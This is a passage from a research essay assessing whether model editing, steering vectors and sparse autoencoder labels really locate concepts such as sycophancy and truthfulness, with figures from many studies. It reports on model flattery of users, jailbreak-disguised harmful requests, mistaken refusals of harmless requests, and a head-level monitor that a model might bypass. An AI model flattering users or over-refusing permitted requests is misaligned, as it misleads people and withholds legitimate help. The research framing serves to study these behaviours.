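The choice of which layer to edit accounted for 94.7% of the variation in edit success. The tracing effect alone accounted for 1.6%, and adding it to the layer raised the total only to 94.8%. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13).

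One weakness is that edits succeeded almost everywhere, with an average score above 96% at every layer except the last. That layer probably supplied most of the variation, which left little for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried three more editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across all of these, the layer accounted for 58.5% of the variation on average. This left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

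More recent work mostly agrees. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, compared three ways of choosing a layer for an updated version of ROME. The differences were largest on WikiBio, a dataset of biographical facts:

| Layer edited | GPT-2 XL | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Best layer for each fact | 89.0% | 93.0% |
| Best single layer for the whole dataset | 82.6% | 85.4% |
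| Layer chosen by causal tracing | 68.9% | 68.2% |

Datta and colleagues used the test data to identify the first two. This put tracing at a disadvantage, but gaps of 14 and 17 points between the two single-layer choices are still hard to explain if tracing finds the best place to edit.

The link between tracing scores and editing success may depend on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that write by gradually filling in masked words. Across layers, the correlation between tracing scores and editing success was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream. A developer therefore can't assume that a link found in one model will hold in her own.

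### The best edit at a chosen place and at a random one

Comparing places is fair only if the researcher uses a good edit at each one. Wang and Veitch (2025) showed how much this matters in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, which studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads. They started from an existing method that trains a probe on each head to tell true answers from false ones, picks the 16 heads with the most accurate probes, and steers those heads towards truthfulness.

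With ordinary steering vectors, editing those 16 heads worked clearly better than editing random sets of 16. This may not show where anything is stored, because the same activations determined both which heads to edit and how to edit them. A head with a poor probe would also get a noisy steering vector, and might fail for that reason alone.

Wang and Veitch therefore searched for the best edit at each place. They trained a small change to the weights so that true answers became more probable relative to false ones, up to a set margin. For each layer, the edit has the form

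new activation = old activation + (a · o) Σ W_h b_h

where o is the combined output of the layer's heads, a determines how strongly the edit responds to that output, and b_h is what the edit adds at head h. Training chooses a and b, but b must be zero for every head outside the chosen set. They scored the model's answers for both truthfulness and informativeness, since a model can avoid falsehoods by saying nothing useful.

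The best edits at the 16 probed heads did about as well as the same training applied to all the heads, but in many cases the best edits at 16 random heads did too. Wang and Veitch then sampled 24 single heads at random. Five of them, none with an accurate probe, were each enough on their own to match training on all the heads. If that rate held throughout the model, about 200 heads would each work alone.

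The edits are less local than "a single head" suggests, because a can respond to every head in the layer, even though only the chosen head's b can be nonzero. The other 19 heads also fell short, so location made some difference, and the probed heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions. The evidence covers one concept in one fairly small model, but it is enough to show that a highly successful edit at one head doesn't mean truthfulness is stored there, because edits at other heads can have the same effect.

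### Do tracing and editing answer different questions?

Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing still shows where information about a fact travels during a run, whereas editing shows where an engineer can best change the answer. Because each layer adds to a running total, an edit at one layer may override what several others contribute. A successful edit at a layer therefore tells us little about whether the fact was stored there.

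If this is right, tracing should agree with other ways of measuring where information travels, even when it disagrees with editing. The experiments on LLaDA and Dream support this. In both models, a gradient-based method and one that disabled feed-forward blocks identified much the same places as tracing, but in Dream, edits worked well over a much wider range of layers.

The reply is a weaker defence of the claim that a fact is stored in one place. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16 with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", to layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 with a third wording. These are only a few examples, but they suggest that tracing finds where a model recalls a fact for a particular prompt, and that the location may differ for another prompt.

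If the reply is right that the two methods answer different questions, a successful edit also can't confirm a tracing result. An edit may even work through a pathway that is normally inactive. Activation patches along a single direction inside a feed-forward block can do this, and *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that for any such patch, there is a rank-one edit that changes the block's output in the same way.

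### What an edited model does with its new fact

If an edit replaces a fact in the one place where the model stores it, everything that depends on the fact should change and other knowledge should stay the same. Early tests checked little of this. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used six methods to correct models' wrong answers to questions, then let the edited models answer in their own words. On Llama-2-7b-chat, the average success rate was 38.5%, compared with about 96% in the usual tests. ROME's success rate fell from 95.5% to 58.5%.

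The usual tests gave the models a lot of help by supplying the correct earlier words of the answer as the model produced each new one, and by cutting off the output at the right length. In one comparison, the cut-off alone raised the score for ROME edits to Llama-3-8B to 95.4%, from 47.8% when the model ended its own answers. One edited model correctly answered "April 1st" to a question about April Fools' Day, then continued the sentence with a false claim about April 2nd.

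Single edits did little harm to unrelated knowledge, but after Yang and colleagues made 1,000 corrections one at a time, scores for preserving unrelated answers averaged 21.3%. The average success rate for the corrections was 9.3% over all methods. A fine-tuning method did best, at 40.5%, while ROME's success rate was 0.1% in all three models tested. GRACE, which keeps its edits in a separate module, preserved unrelated answers perfectly but got only about 2% of its corrections right.

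Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested whether edited models had learned the meaning of the new fact. A typical edit changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The edited models also answered "English" when asked to complete a sentence saying that her mother tongue "is not", even if they had been edited with a sentence saying that it is not English. The performance of all nine methods tested collapsed on negated prompts across four datasets, and was also much worse when the model had to judge whether the new fact was true or false.

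Liu and colleagues suspect that the edits create a shortcut from the name "Darrieux" to the word "English". The true/false results are probably the better evidence, because even an unedited model might do badly at completing a sentence that ends in "is not". Either way, such an edit changes what the model tends to write after a name, which falls well short of replacing a stored fact.

Edits can also fail to carry over to other implied facts. Meng and colleagues noted that ROME works in one direction, so changing the model's output about the Space Needle doesn't change its answer when asked for Seattle's iconic landmark. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) found a possible reason why edits to rules don't carry over to particular cases. In GPT-J, tracing placed a rule's formula and description in layers 2–4, but its instances in layers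 13–15. An edit that fails on implied facts may therefore still have changed one of several places that matter for the original fact.

### An alignment edit, component by component

Alignment researchers sometimes choose where to edit a model based on earlier work on facts. *CounterMoral* (2026) used ROME to change moral judgements in GPT2-XL, editing the layer that an editing library sets by default rather than using tracing to choose one. This can show whether such edits work, but it gives no evidence that the model stores its moral judgements at that layer.

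Steer2Edit, the method by Sun and colleagues that converts steering vectors into weight edits, chooses locations for itself. Its alignment score for component i, which is an attention head or a feed-forward neuron, is

gᵢ = cos(v, Wᵢμᵢ)

where v is the steering vector from the same layer, Wᵢ is the component's output weights and μᵢ is its average input. The score determines the strength of the edit, λᵢ:

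λᵢ = sign(gᵢ) × max(|gᵢ| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α))

Here ρ limits the total amount of editing and α controls how many components escape it. With ρ = 0.2 and α = 0.8, for example, a head that scores 0.20 gets a strength of 1, one that scores −0.18 gets −0.5, and one that scores 0.10 gets no edit. The change to the weights is

ΔWᵢ = λᵢ v̂ k̂ᵢᵀ

where v̂ is the steering vector scaled to length 1, and k̂ᵢ is Wᵢᵀv scaled in the same way. This choice of k̂ᵢ makes the edit respond most to inputs for which the component already writes strongly along v. A positive λᵢ amplifies that contribution and a negative one weakens it.

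There is good evidence that the edits affect refusals. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, they raised the refusal rate for harmful requests disguised by two kinds of attack from 49.9% to 88.2%. Average accuracy on mathematics, programming and common-sense questions fell substantially, from 35.5% to 28.0%. The model also refused slightly more borderline but harmless requests (66.4%, up from 60.1%). Steering that caused about as many of these mistaken refusals produced a refusal rate of only 60.5% on the harmful requests, so the edits did more than make the model refuse indiscriminately.

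Sun and colleagues also make three claims about location, which need different evidence. The broadest is that attention heads matter more than feed-forward neurons for safety and truthfulness, while neurons matter more for shortening a model's reasoning. They tested this by editing one type of component at a time. For safety, editing heads alone came close to the best combined edit, and editing neurons alone had much less effect. For shorter reasoning, editing neurons produced most of the effect. This supports the claim for Steer2Edit's kind of edit, though a different kind might achieve more with the component type that had less effect here.

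The second claim is that safety depends on a small set of components. Sun and colleagues point out that spreading the edits over all components reduced refusals on Llama-2 to almost zero. But it also reduced average accuracy on ordinary tasks to 6.3%. An edit that damages a model this badly would probably disrupt refusals whichever components produced them.

The most specific claim is that the edits reveal which individual heads govern a behaviour. Sun and colleagues don't report what happens when they give the same edit strengths to randomly chosen heads, so they haven't ruled out that many other sets would also work. Two of their comparisons add to the doubt. One variant kept the same number of top-scoring components but set their strengths by a different rule, and refusals on Llama-2 fell to 41.3%, below the unedited model, so choosing high-scoring components was not enough. A rival steering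 method that selected its own attention units reached a refusal rate of 87.5%, almost the same as Steer2Edit, although accuracy on other tasks fell to 16.0%.

The edits are interpretable in the sense that anyone can list which components changed and by how much. That list describes the intervention, but explaining what causes the original model to refuse would take more evidence.

### Controls for a location claim

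Suppose our developer edits one attention head and finds that the model flatters its users less. She needs five controls before she says that sycophancy is located there.

| Control | What she does | What would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Random sites | Edits many randomly chosen heads | Many of them work as well |
| Best edit at each site | Optimises the edit separately for every head, with the same limits and data | The chosen head loses its lead |
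| Paraphrases | Repeats the search and the test with reworded prompts | Other wordings point to other heads, or the edit stops working |
| Implied facts | Checks what should follow from the change, such as true/false judgements of the same mistaken opinions | The model changes its wording but still treats the opinions as true |
| Unrelated tasks | Tests general abilities and agreement with correct statements | Flattery falls only because the model gets worse or disagrees with everything |

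The first two controls belong together, because a random head with a badly chosen edit is too easy to beat. They test the place, whereas random directions test the vector. If m of n random heads do at least as well as hers, she can report

(m + 1) / (n + 1)

as a rough measure of how easily a head picked by chance would rank as high. With Wang and Veitch's five successes in 24, a chosen head that merely matched the best edits would get 6/25, or 24%, which is weak evidence that it is special. If none of 99 random heads matched hers, the figure would be 1%.

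How much she needs to show depends on what she means by "located". If she means only that editing this head can reduce flattery, the original experiment is enough. If she means that the head is an unusually good place to intervene, editing it has to reduce flattery more than editing the random heads does. If she plans to detect flattery by monitoring that head alone, she also has to show that the model can't flatter users by another route while the head's activity looks normal.

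## Experiments on steering: is the effect due to the named concept?

The averaging recipe captures whatever differs between the two sets of examples, so a steering vector can work well even if it is named after the wrong concept. If the vector doesn't work reliably, there is little point in arguing about what it represents.

### How reliably does steering work?

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested the averaging recipe on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about a model's personality and attitudes. Averaged over all the sets, steering moved the model towards the intended answers. But on about a third of the questions, it made the intended answer less likely relative to the alternative. That share ranged from 3% in the best set to 50% in the worst.

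They also built each vector in seven ways, varying whether the prompt included an answer letter, an instruction or worked examples. The seven methods worked about equally well, but the vectors often pointed in different directions. Their cosine similarities, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. It is hard to call any one of them "the" direction for a behaviour when another, at nearly a right angle to it, works about as well.

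Steering worked best on question sets where the differences between paired activations pointed in similar directions. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, found a similar pattern in six newer models and 38 datasets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = |μ|² / (total variance of positive activations + total variance of negative activations)

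where μ is the average difference between the two sets. If μ has length 2 and each set has a total variance of 1, the ratio is 2. If each set has a total variance of 20, the ratio is 0.1 and the sets overlap heavily. The ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, which is how steeply the model's preference changes as the vector gets stronger. A developer can therefore get some idea of whether a vector will work before she steers with it.

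Bhattarai and Alhanai also simulated activations that contained a known direction. The ratio had a correlation of 0.91 with how close the averaged vector came to that direction. This suggests that a high ratio is good evidence of having recovered the right direction when one exists, but a real model might have no single direction for sycophancy.

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and Lynch (2024) found that steerability depends more on the dataset than on the model. For some concepts, spurious biases accounted for a substantial part of the effect, and some vectors stopped working after reasonable changes to the prompt.

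Other kinds of steering work much better in some models than in others. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested two kinds of vector meant to replace worked examples in the prompt, using up to 36 models and 11 word tasks, such as giving a country's capital. A task vector is an activation copied from a prompt that contains examples, and a function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the attention heads that matter most for the task. In 35% of model–task combinations, task vectors recovered at least 90% of the accuracy the model reached with five examples. Function vectors did so in 20% with their usual settings and in 52% after an extensive search for better ones.

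These results show how risky it is to generalise from one model, though the percentages don't carry over to our developer's method, which uses mean-difference vectors. The results also bear on claims about location, because function vectors depend on the assumption that a few heads carry the task. In one version of Mistral 7B, the vector for capitals didn't work until it included 128 heads, about a tenth of the total, and it kept improving up to 512.

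### Steering compared with prompts and fine-tuning

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared steering with simpler ways of getting a model to bring up a concept. They took 500 concepts from the labels of sparse autoencoder features and tested two Gemma 2 models at two layers each. Another language model rated each reply from 0 to 2 for whether it expressed the concept, whether it was relevant to the instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

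score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

A reply rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the score zero. A method therefore can't score well by making the model just repeat "Golden Gate Bridge".

They also tested how well each method detects a concept in a text, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Detecting the concept | Steering towards it (0–2) |
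|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (fine-tunes small changes to activations) | not tested | 0.741 |
| ReFT-r1 (trains one direction to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen by how well it detects | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

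The methods rank very differently on detection (first column) and steering (second column). Mean-difference vectors detected concepts about as well as any other method, but steered far worse than a prompt. Choosing sparse autoencoder features by how well they detected the concept greatly improved detection and made steering slightly worse. So a direction can carry reliable information about a concept and still be a poor way to control it. A developer who says her vector represents sycophancy because it separates flattering replies from blunt ones is relying on evidence about detection.

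Later methods have narrowed or closed the gap with prompting. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) found that prompting Llama-3.2-3B to be sycophantic changed its activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others. Adding the same vector at every token therefore imitates a prompt poorly, which was the concern about timing discussed under the mechanistic standard. Heyman and Vandeputte trained a method that acts at every layer and chooses a separate strength for each token. It scored 0.871 on the smaller Gemma model, compared with 0.731 for prompting, and 1.120 on the larger one, compared with 1.075 for prompting.

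Other studies have also improved on the early results. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoders can beat simple baselines when the steering strength is chosen separately for each feature. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) found that a trained "shift adapter" scored 0.867, close to the 0.914 of a common fine-tuning method. Its test differed too much from the original for these scores to be compared with the ones above.

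Steering's advantage over prompting disappears when researchers count more side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on 15 measures, including mathematics, social bias and resistance to attacks. Every activation steering method that expressed concepts more strongly than the main prompting method also did more damage overall. On the smaller Gemma model, prompting raised the concept rating by 0.96 and lowered relevance by 0.11. Heyman and Vandeputte's method raised the concept rating by 1.31 but lowered relevance by 0.48. Steering with the plain mean difference raised the concept rating by only 0.31 and lowered relevance by 0.27. When the prompts were in other languages, the plain mean difference kept 46% of its overall benefit, while prompting kept all of its benefit.

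Most of these concepts are topics and styles, so the results may not hold for sycophancy.

### The null-space argument

Even if a vector had no visible side effects, other vectors might produce the same replies. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that other vectors always do, and that a vector's effect on behaviour therefore can't show that it represents a concept. In the terms of the interventionist standard, the vector is not identifiable.

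Their argument starts with logits, the raw scores that a model gives to each possible next token before it turns them into probabilities. For a small enough push, the effect of steering is roughly linear:

logits(h + αv) ≈ logits(h) + αJv

The Jacobian J has one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each number in the activation. Each entry is the rate at which that token's logit changes as that number increases. The null space of J is the set of changes v₀ to the activation for which Jv₀ = 0. Adding such a v₀ to the steering vector v doesn't change its effect on the logits, because J(v + v₀) = Jv.

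Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and three tokens have these slopes:

| Token | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 1 | −1 |
| "Sure" | 2 | −2 |
| "No" | −1 | 1 |

Steering with v = (3, 1) raises "Yes" by 3 − 1 = 2, raises "Sure" by 4 and lowers "No" by 2. Steering with w = (−1, −3) has the same effects, since −1 + 3 is also 2, even though the two vectors point in largely opposite directions (their cosine similarity is −0.6). They differ by (4, 4), and adding the same amount to both coordinates has no effect here.

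The argument is valid, but it requires a null space that contains a nonzero vector. If we add a fourth token, "Perhaps", with slopes of 0 and 1, then v raises its logit by 1 and w lowers it by 3, so their effects on the logits differ. Any change to the two numbers now changes at least one of the four logits.

In real models, J has far more rows than columns. Venkatesh and Kurapath give typical figures of about 50,000 tokens and 2,000 to 8,000 activation numbers, so J could easily have full rank, which would leave no null space. The slopes also change from prompt to prompt, and two vectors are equivalent only if they have the same effect on every prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath reply that the effective rank is much lower, because the logits respond only weakly to changes in most directions. If they are right, many vectors are nearly equivalent, but a sensitive enough test could still tell them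 apart.

Venkatesh and Kurapath didn't measure the effective rank of J. They collected activations from 200 prompts and counted the directions in which these varied appreciably, finding 57 to 63 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose activations have 4,096 dimensions. This shows how activations normally vary, but the later layers may also respond to directions in which activations rarely vary. The method would also find many unused directions in any model this wide, because 200 activations can't vary in more than 199 directions. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they haven't verified that the directions in which activations vary are the same ones the later layers respond to.

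A better argument for a similar conclusion is that behavioural tests rarely measure every logit. If the developer records a single number, such as how often the model agrees, then J has only one row. In a model with 4,096 activation numbers, that leaves 4,095 independent directions that don't affect the result, at least for small pushes. In the example, anyone who recorded only "Yes" would again find no difference between v and w, even with "Perhaps" in the vocabulary. But vectors that match on one behaviour may differ on others, so the developer can measure more behaviours to try to tell them apart.

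### What the tests on two models found

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested their argument on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. They built each vector v from 50 pairs of prompts and applied it at a middle layer. They then used automatic classifiers to compare replies under v with replies under v + r, where r is a random vector at right angles to v. They reported Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the spread of the individual scores, and treated anything below 0.2 as negligible.

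With ten random vectors for each trait, the average was about 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. A larger test with 50 random vectors gave averages from 0.08 to 0.29, above the threshold in three of the ten combinations of model and trait. In a test that varied the kind of prompt, the difference for truthfulness and agreeableness reached about 0.7 on the ordinary prompts. The paper attributes this to noisy classifiers. That may be right, but if the classifiers are that noisy, the small differences they measure are also weaker evidence.

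The random vectors had length 1, and Venkatesh and Kurapath don't give the length of v. Adding r turns v by 45 degrees if v has length 1, but by less than 6 degrees if v has length 10, in which case it would be surprising if the replies changed much.

A separate test avoids this problem by making r as long as v and measuring how far the logits move. The results count against the idea that r is invisible. On formality in Qwen, steering moved the logits by 43.7, and adding r moved them by a further 40.9. Across all ten combinations, adding r moved the logits 54% to 105% as far as steering did.

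Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that replacing v with v + r had less effect than replacing it with an unrelated random vector of the same length, with ratios from 0.47 to 0.73. But the distances between the vectors would produce a ratio of about 1/√2, or 0.71, even if the model responded equally to every direction. If v has length L, then v + r is L away from v, while an unrelated vector is about √2 × L away because it is nearly at right angles to v. Qwen's ratios are all close to 0.71. Llama's are lower, so distance alone doesn't explain them.

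A comparison between steering and no steering would help most. Venkatesh and Kurapath plot the classifier scores from a steering strength of zero upwards and say that steering reliably shifts behaviour, but give no effect size. Without one, a small difference between v and v + r could mean that both work or that neither has much effect. Trait scores for r alone would also help.

This matters most for their most striking result, which compares the mean differences with a second set of vectors built from the direction in which activations vary most. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.54, but the replies differed by only 0.19. Opposed vectors can have the same effect, as the two-number example shows. But a direction of greatest variation has no natural sign. Multiplying it by −1 gives an equally valid vector with a cosine similarity of +0.54, which should push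 sentiment the other way under the linear approximation. Weak steering would explain the result more simply. Wu and colleagues found that vectors of this second kind steered even worse than mean differences in the models they tested, with an average score of 0.105.

So the experiments don't establish that the vectors are equivalent, but steering vectors still don't seem to be unique. Braun and colleagues' seven kinds of vector support this conclusion, as do the role vectors that Kelkar and colleagues used against sycophancy.

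### Matching controls by their side effects

If many vectors work, the developer can at least test whether hers works better than vectors unrelated to sycophancy. Researchers usually compare a steering vector with random vectors of the same length. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) argue in *SteerCheck* that these are poor controls, because later layers respond strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others. A random vector might change sycophancy less only because it has less effect on the model overall.

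They match vectors by how much they disturb unrelated text. For a set of neutral prompts, they calculate

κ = average KL(original probabilities ‖ steered probabilities)

KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero when they are identical. If the probabilities of two tokens shift from 50/50 to about 71/29, the KL divergence is 0.1. The researchers adjusted the strength of every vector until κ was between 0.09 and 0.11. Doctors might similarly compare two drugs at doses with equally bad side effects, since a milligram of one may be far stronger than a milligram of the other. The researchers used only the neutral prompts to set the strength, so they couldn't tune a vector to do well on the sycophancy test. The match depends on which neutral prompts they choose.

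Their main test used the averaging recipe to build an anti-sycophancy vector at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B. They compared it with three families of 320 controls:

- Random directions can point anywhere in activation space.
- Subspace directions are random mixtures of the eight directions in which the activations vary most, so they resemble ordinary activity more closely.
- Sign-randomised directions come from the same pairs as the real vector. For each pair, the researchers in effect toss a coin to decide which answer counts as the sycophantic one, then average as usual. This keeps the data and the method but scrambles the labels.

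The real vector moved the score by 4.23 on average, in the direction of less sycophancy.

| Controls | Controls that did better | Corrected p-value | Controls with a cosine of at least 0.5 to the real vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0% |
| Subspace | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 7.8% |
| Sign-randomised | 4 of 320 | 0.016 | 25.3% |

The p-values use the same formula as the random-site control for weight edits, with a correction for three comparisons. Luo and colleagues set a limit of 0.01 in advance. For the sign-randomised family, the formula gives (4 + 1)/(320 + 1) = 0.016, so the vector failed that comparison.

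The second part of the full test covered the questions where steering worked worst. The seventh-worst result out of 128 was −1.5, so steering clearly pushed the model towards sycophancy on at least seven questions. The vector did no better than any of the three families on this part. Braun and colleagues found the same problem in an older model. Luo and colleagues caution that they don't know how well this part of the test detects a real difference, so failing it isn't evidence that the vector has no specific effect.

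### When the controls contain the vector

The four sign-randomised directions that outperformed the real vector were close copies of it, with cosine similarities between 0.80 and 0.93, so scrambling the labels had not removed the original direction.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that all 128 pairs had exactly the same difference, d. Tossing a coin to choose the sign of each difference gives some copies of d and some of −d. They mostly cancel, but anything left over is a multiple of d. When the researcher scales up this remainder to match the other vectors on KL divergence, she gets either the original vector or its exact opposite. Using more pairs wouldn't help, because she would scale up the smaller remainder by more.

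Real pairs differ from one another, so the copies are less exact. Luo and colleagues derive a measure of how much of the target direction to expect in the controls:

A = typical size of a pair's difference along the average direction / typical size of the whole difference

Here "typical size" means the root mean square. In the extreme case, A is 1. In the Qwen3-14B test, A was 0.61, and the controls' cosines had a standard deviation of 0.58. Across 21 combinations of model, behaviour and layer, the standard deviation was at least 0.44.

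This leakage does not make the p-value wrong, because the coin tosses would still give a fair comparison if the labels were interchangeable. But a vector that fails the test has been compared partly with diluted versions of itself, so its failure is little evidence about whether unrelated directions would do as well. Yang and colleagues' comparison of 23 steering methods includes a similar control, a mean difference between randomly divided examples, which may well have the same problem.

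The leakage was also useful because Luo and colleagues now had 960 vectors that were matched on κ but contained varying amounts of the original.

| Cosine with the real vector | Average effect, as a share of the real vector's |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.69 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

The direction clearly matters, since vectors pointing the opposite way increased sycophancy. But vectors with essentially nothing in common with the real one still produced over a quarter of its effect, and a vector with a cosine of only 0.30 to the real one produced nearly three-quarters. Beating random directions therefore shows that the vector points roughly the right way, but doesn't show that it is the best or only choice. Luo and colleagues did this analysis after seeing the results, on one behaviour at one layer of one model, and the table pools families that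 differ in other ways.

The test was also run on vectors that ought to pass, to check that passing is possible. A vector for continuing English text in French passed both parts against all three families in Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. A vector for making text less toxic passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. These tests used more questions, more controls and a more balanced way of flipping the labels. None of the three passes held up under a check that allowed for the labels being slightly less than interchangeable, so these results are encouraging but not secure.

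### Does it reduce sycophancy or just disagree?

None of these controls can show that a vector represents the concept it is named after. In the examples used to build Luo and colleagues' vector, the answer that resisted the user always began with "No" and the sycophantic one always began with "Yes". A vector for saying "No" could therefore outperform every random direction and still have nothing to do with sycophancy.

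Luo and colleagues tried to distinguish reduced sycophancy from general opposition to the user. They used 64 facts, each presented once by a user who got it wrong and once by a user who got it right. A vector that reduces sycophancy should improve the answers to mistaken users without worsening the answers to correct ones. They tested Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite and scored each model's answers in two ways. Steering improved the score when the user was wrong in all four combinations of model and scoring method. In three of them, it also lowered the score when the user was right, which looks more like general opposition (Buchan's vector had a similar problem). In the fourth, the share of correct answers to mistaken users fell from 79.7% to 78.1%, although the score had gone up.

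The results were different for written replies, which three people rated without knowing which ones came from the steered model. In DeepSeek, steering raised the share of correct replies to mistaken users by 17 percentage points and did no detectable harm when users were right. In Qwen, the gain was under 2 points, too small to distinguish from chance. DeepSeek's vector looked like opposition when the researchers scored fixed answers but like factual correction when people rated written replies, so a developer could defend either name by reporting only the test that supports it.

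### How both studies can be right

Venkatesh and Kurapath conclude that many vectors are interchangeable, whereas Luo and colleagues find that direction makes a large difference. These findings are consistent once we separate the part of a vector that lies along v from the rest.

Let g be the direction in activation space that raises the behaviour score fastest. For small pushes, the effect of adding any vector is proportional to its dot product with g. Adding r to v gives

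g · (v + r) = g · v + g · r

In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random r is nearly at right angles to g, so the last term is usually small. The combined vector works about as well as v because it still contains all of v. By itself, r would do much less. It can still move many logits, as it did in Venkatesh and Kurapath's test, but as they point out, those changes don't add up to a consistent shift in politeness or sentiment.

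Luo and colleagues' table is consistent with this. When r is as long as v, the cosine between v and v + r is 0.71. Luo and colleagues found that vectors with a cosine of about 0.69 had 91% of the full effect, even after they adjusted the strength to match the others. The two studies used different models and behaviours, so the agreement is only rough.

The vector v need not be close to g either. In Qwen3-14B, the cosine between them was about 0.15. Most of v was therefore doing something other than raising the score, and many other vectors could have the same small but effective component. A vector can thus have a real, directional effect without being unique, so the developer can't tell from the effect alone what she has found.

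### What would justify the name

Our developer has to show that her vector's effect comes from changing sycophancy, which takes four kinds of evidence. She doesn't have to show that it is the only vector that reduces sycophancy, which would be too much to ask and is probably false.

1. Her vector should outperform controls that disturb unrelated text equally. She should report how closely each family of controls resembles her vector, and how many individual questions moved the wrong way.
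2. She should test cases where the name and its rivals predict different results. Users who are right separate sycophancy from agreement in general. Questions where the flattering answer is "No" separate it from a habit of saying "Yes".
3. She should build vectors for the nearest rivals, such as politeness and confidence, and compare them at the same κ. Suppose her vector cuts agreement with mistaken users by 20 points and a politeness vector cuts it by 18. The result then gives her little reason to prefer "sycophancy" as the name, unless the two vectors clearly differ on other tests.
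4. The effect should carry over to new examples and to ordinary written replies. Luo and colleagues' vectors had trouble here. On a new set of factual claims, with vectors rebuilt for the purpose, steering improved the share of correct answers in none of three models.

If several vectors built in different ways pass the test, a researcher can look for a component they share and test it in the same way. A claim about that component would be easier to defend than one about any single vector, because it wouldn't depend on the quirks of one set of examples. If the vectors share no such component, there may be several ways to reduce the model's flattery, and "the sycophancy direction" would be the wrong description for all of them.

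## Experiments on feature labels and circuits: do explanations beat random baselines and rivals?

Our developer could turn down a sparse autoencoder feature already labeled "flattery", or edit a circuit that researchers have already linked to flattery, instead of building a vector and justifying its name. The intervention then looks interpretable because of the label or the circuit, so she needs to know how well researchers have tested those.

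### How a label gets its score

A sparse autoencoder often has tens of thousands of features, too many for people to label by hand, so language models usually write the labels and grade them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a typical procedure:

1. They collected up to 15 passages on which the feature was most active.
2. GPT-4o-mini read these passages and wrote a short label, such as "math expressions".
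3. They assembled 100 test passages. Half activated the feature to varying degrees, and half were random passages that didn't.
4. A separate GPT-4o-mini, given only the label, predicted which test passages activated the feature.

The score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing gives 0.5. Researchers still rely on such scores. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports 0.866 for neurons in a model that limits how many can be active at once, compared with 0.667 for an ordinary model of the same width. The comparison shows that sparsity makes neurons easier to describe, but because both models were trained, it doesn't show that the descriptions capture something the model learned.

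A label can also score highly when it is much too broad, because half the test passages activate the feature and very few ordinary passages do. Suppose a "flattery" feature is active on 1 passage in 1,000, and predictions from its label are right for 90% of the passages that activate it and 90% of those that don't. Out of 100,000 ordinary passages, the predictions would flag 90 of the 100 that activate the feature, along with 9,990 that don't. Fewer than 1% of the flagged passages would activate the feature, even though the label scores 0.90.

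### Good scores from untrained models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) asked whether labels score well only when a model has learned something. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. Some copies had the models' weights from before training. In others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of similar size. As a control, they used the trained model but gave each word a new random representation every time it appeared.

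The main method was fuzzing, in which a language model sees passages with certain words marked and judges whether those words are the ones that activate the feature. In the largest Pythia model, the results for trained and random weights overlapped, while the control was close to chance. The gap between trained and random weights was wider in small models, which fits an earlier finding that label scores separate trained from random one-layer models.

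The control suggests that random models do so well because they still represent the same word in a consistent way, so an autoencoder can find a feature for that word. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one feature was active on "papers" in passages about sandpaper, essays and vehicle documents. The feature was probably just responding to the word, but its label mentioned academic papers and court documents, which makes it sound as though the model had a concept of written documents.

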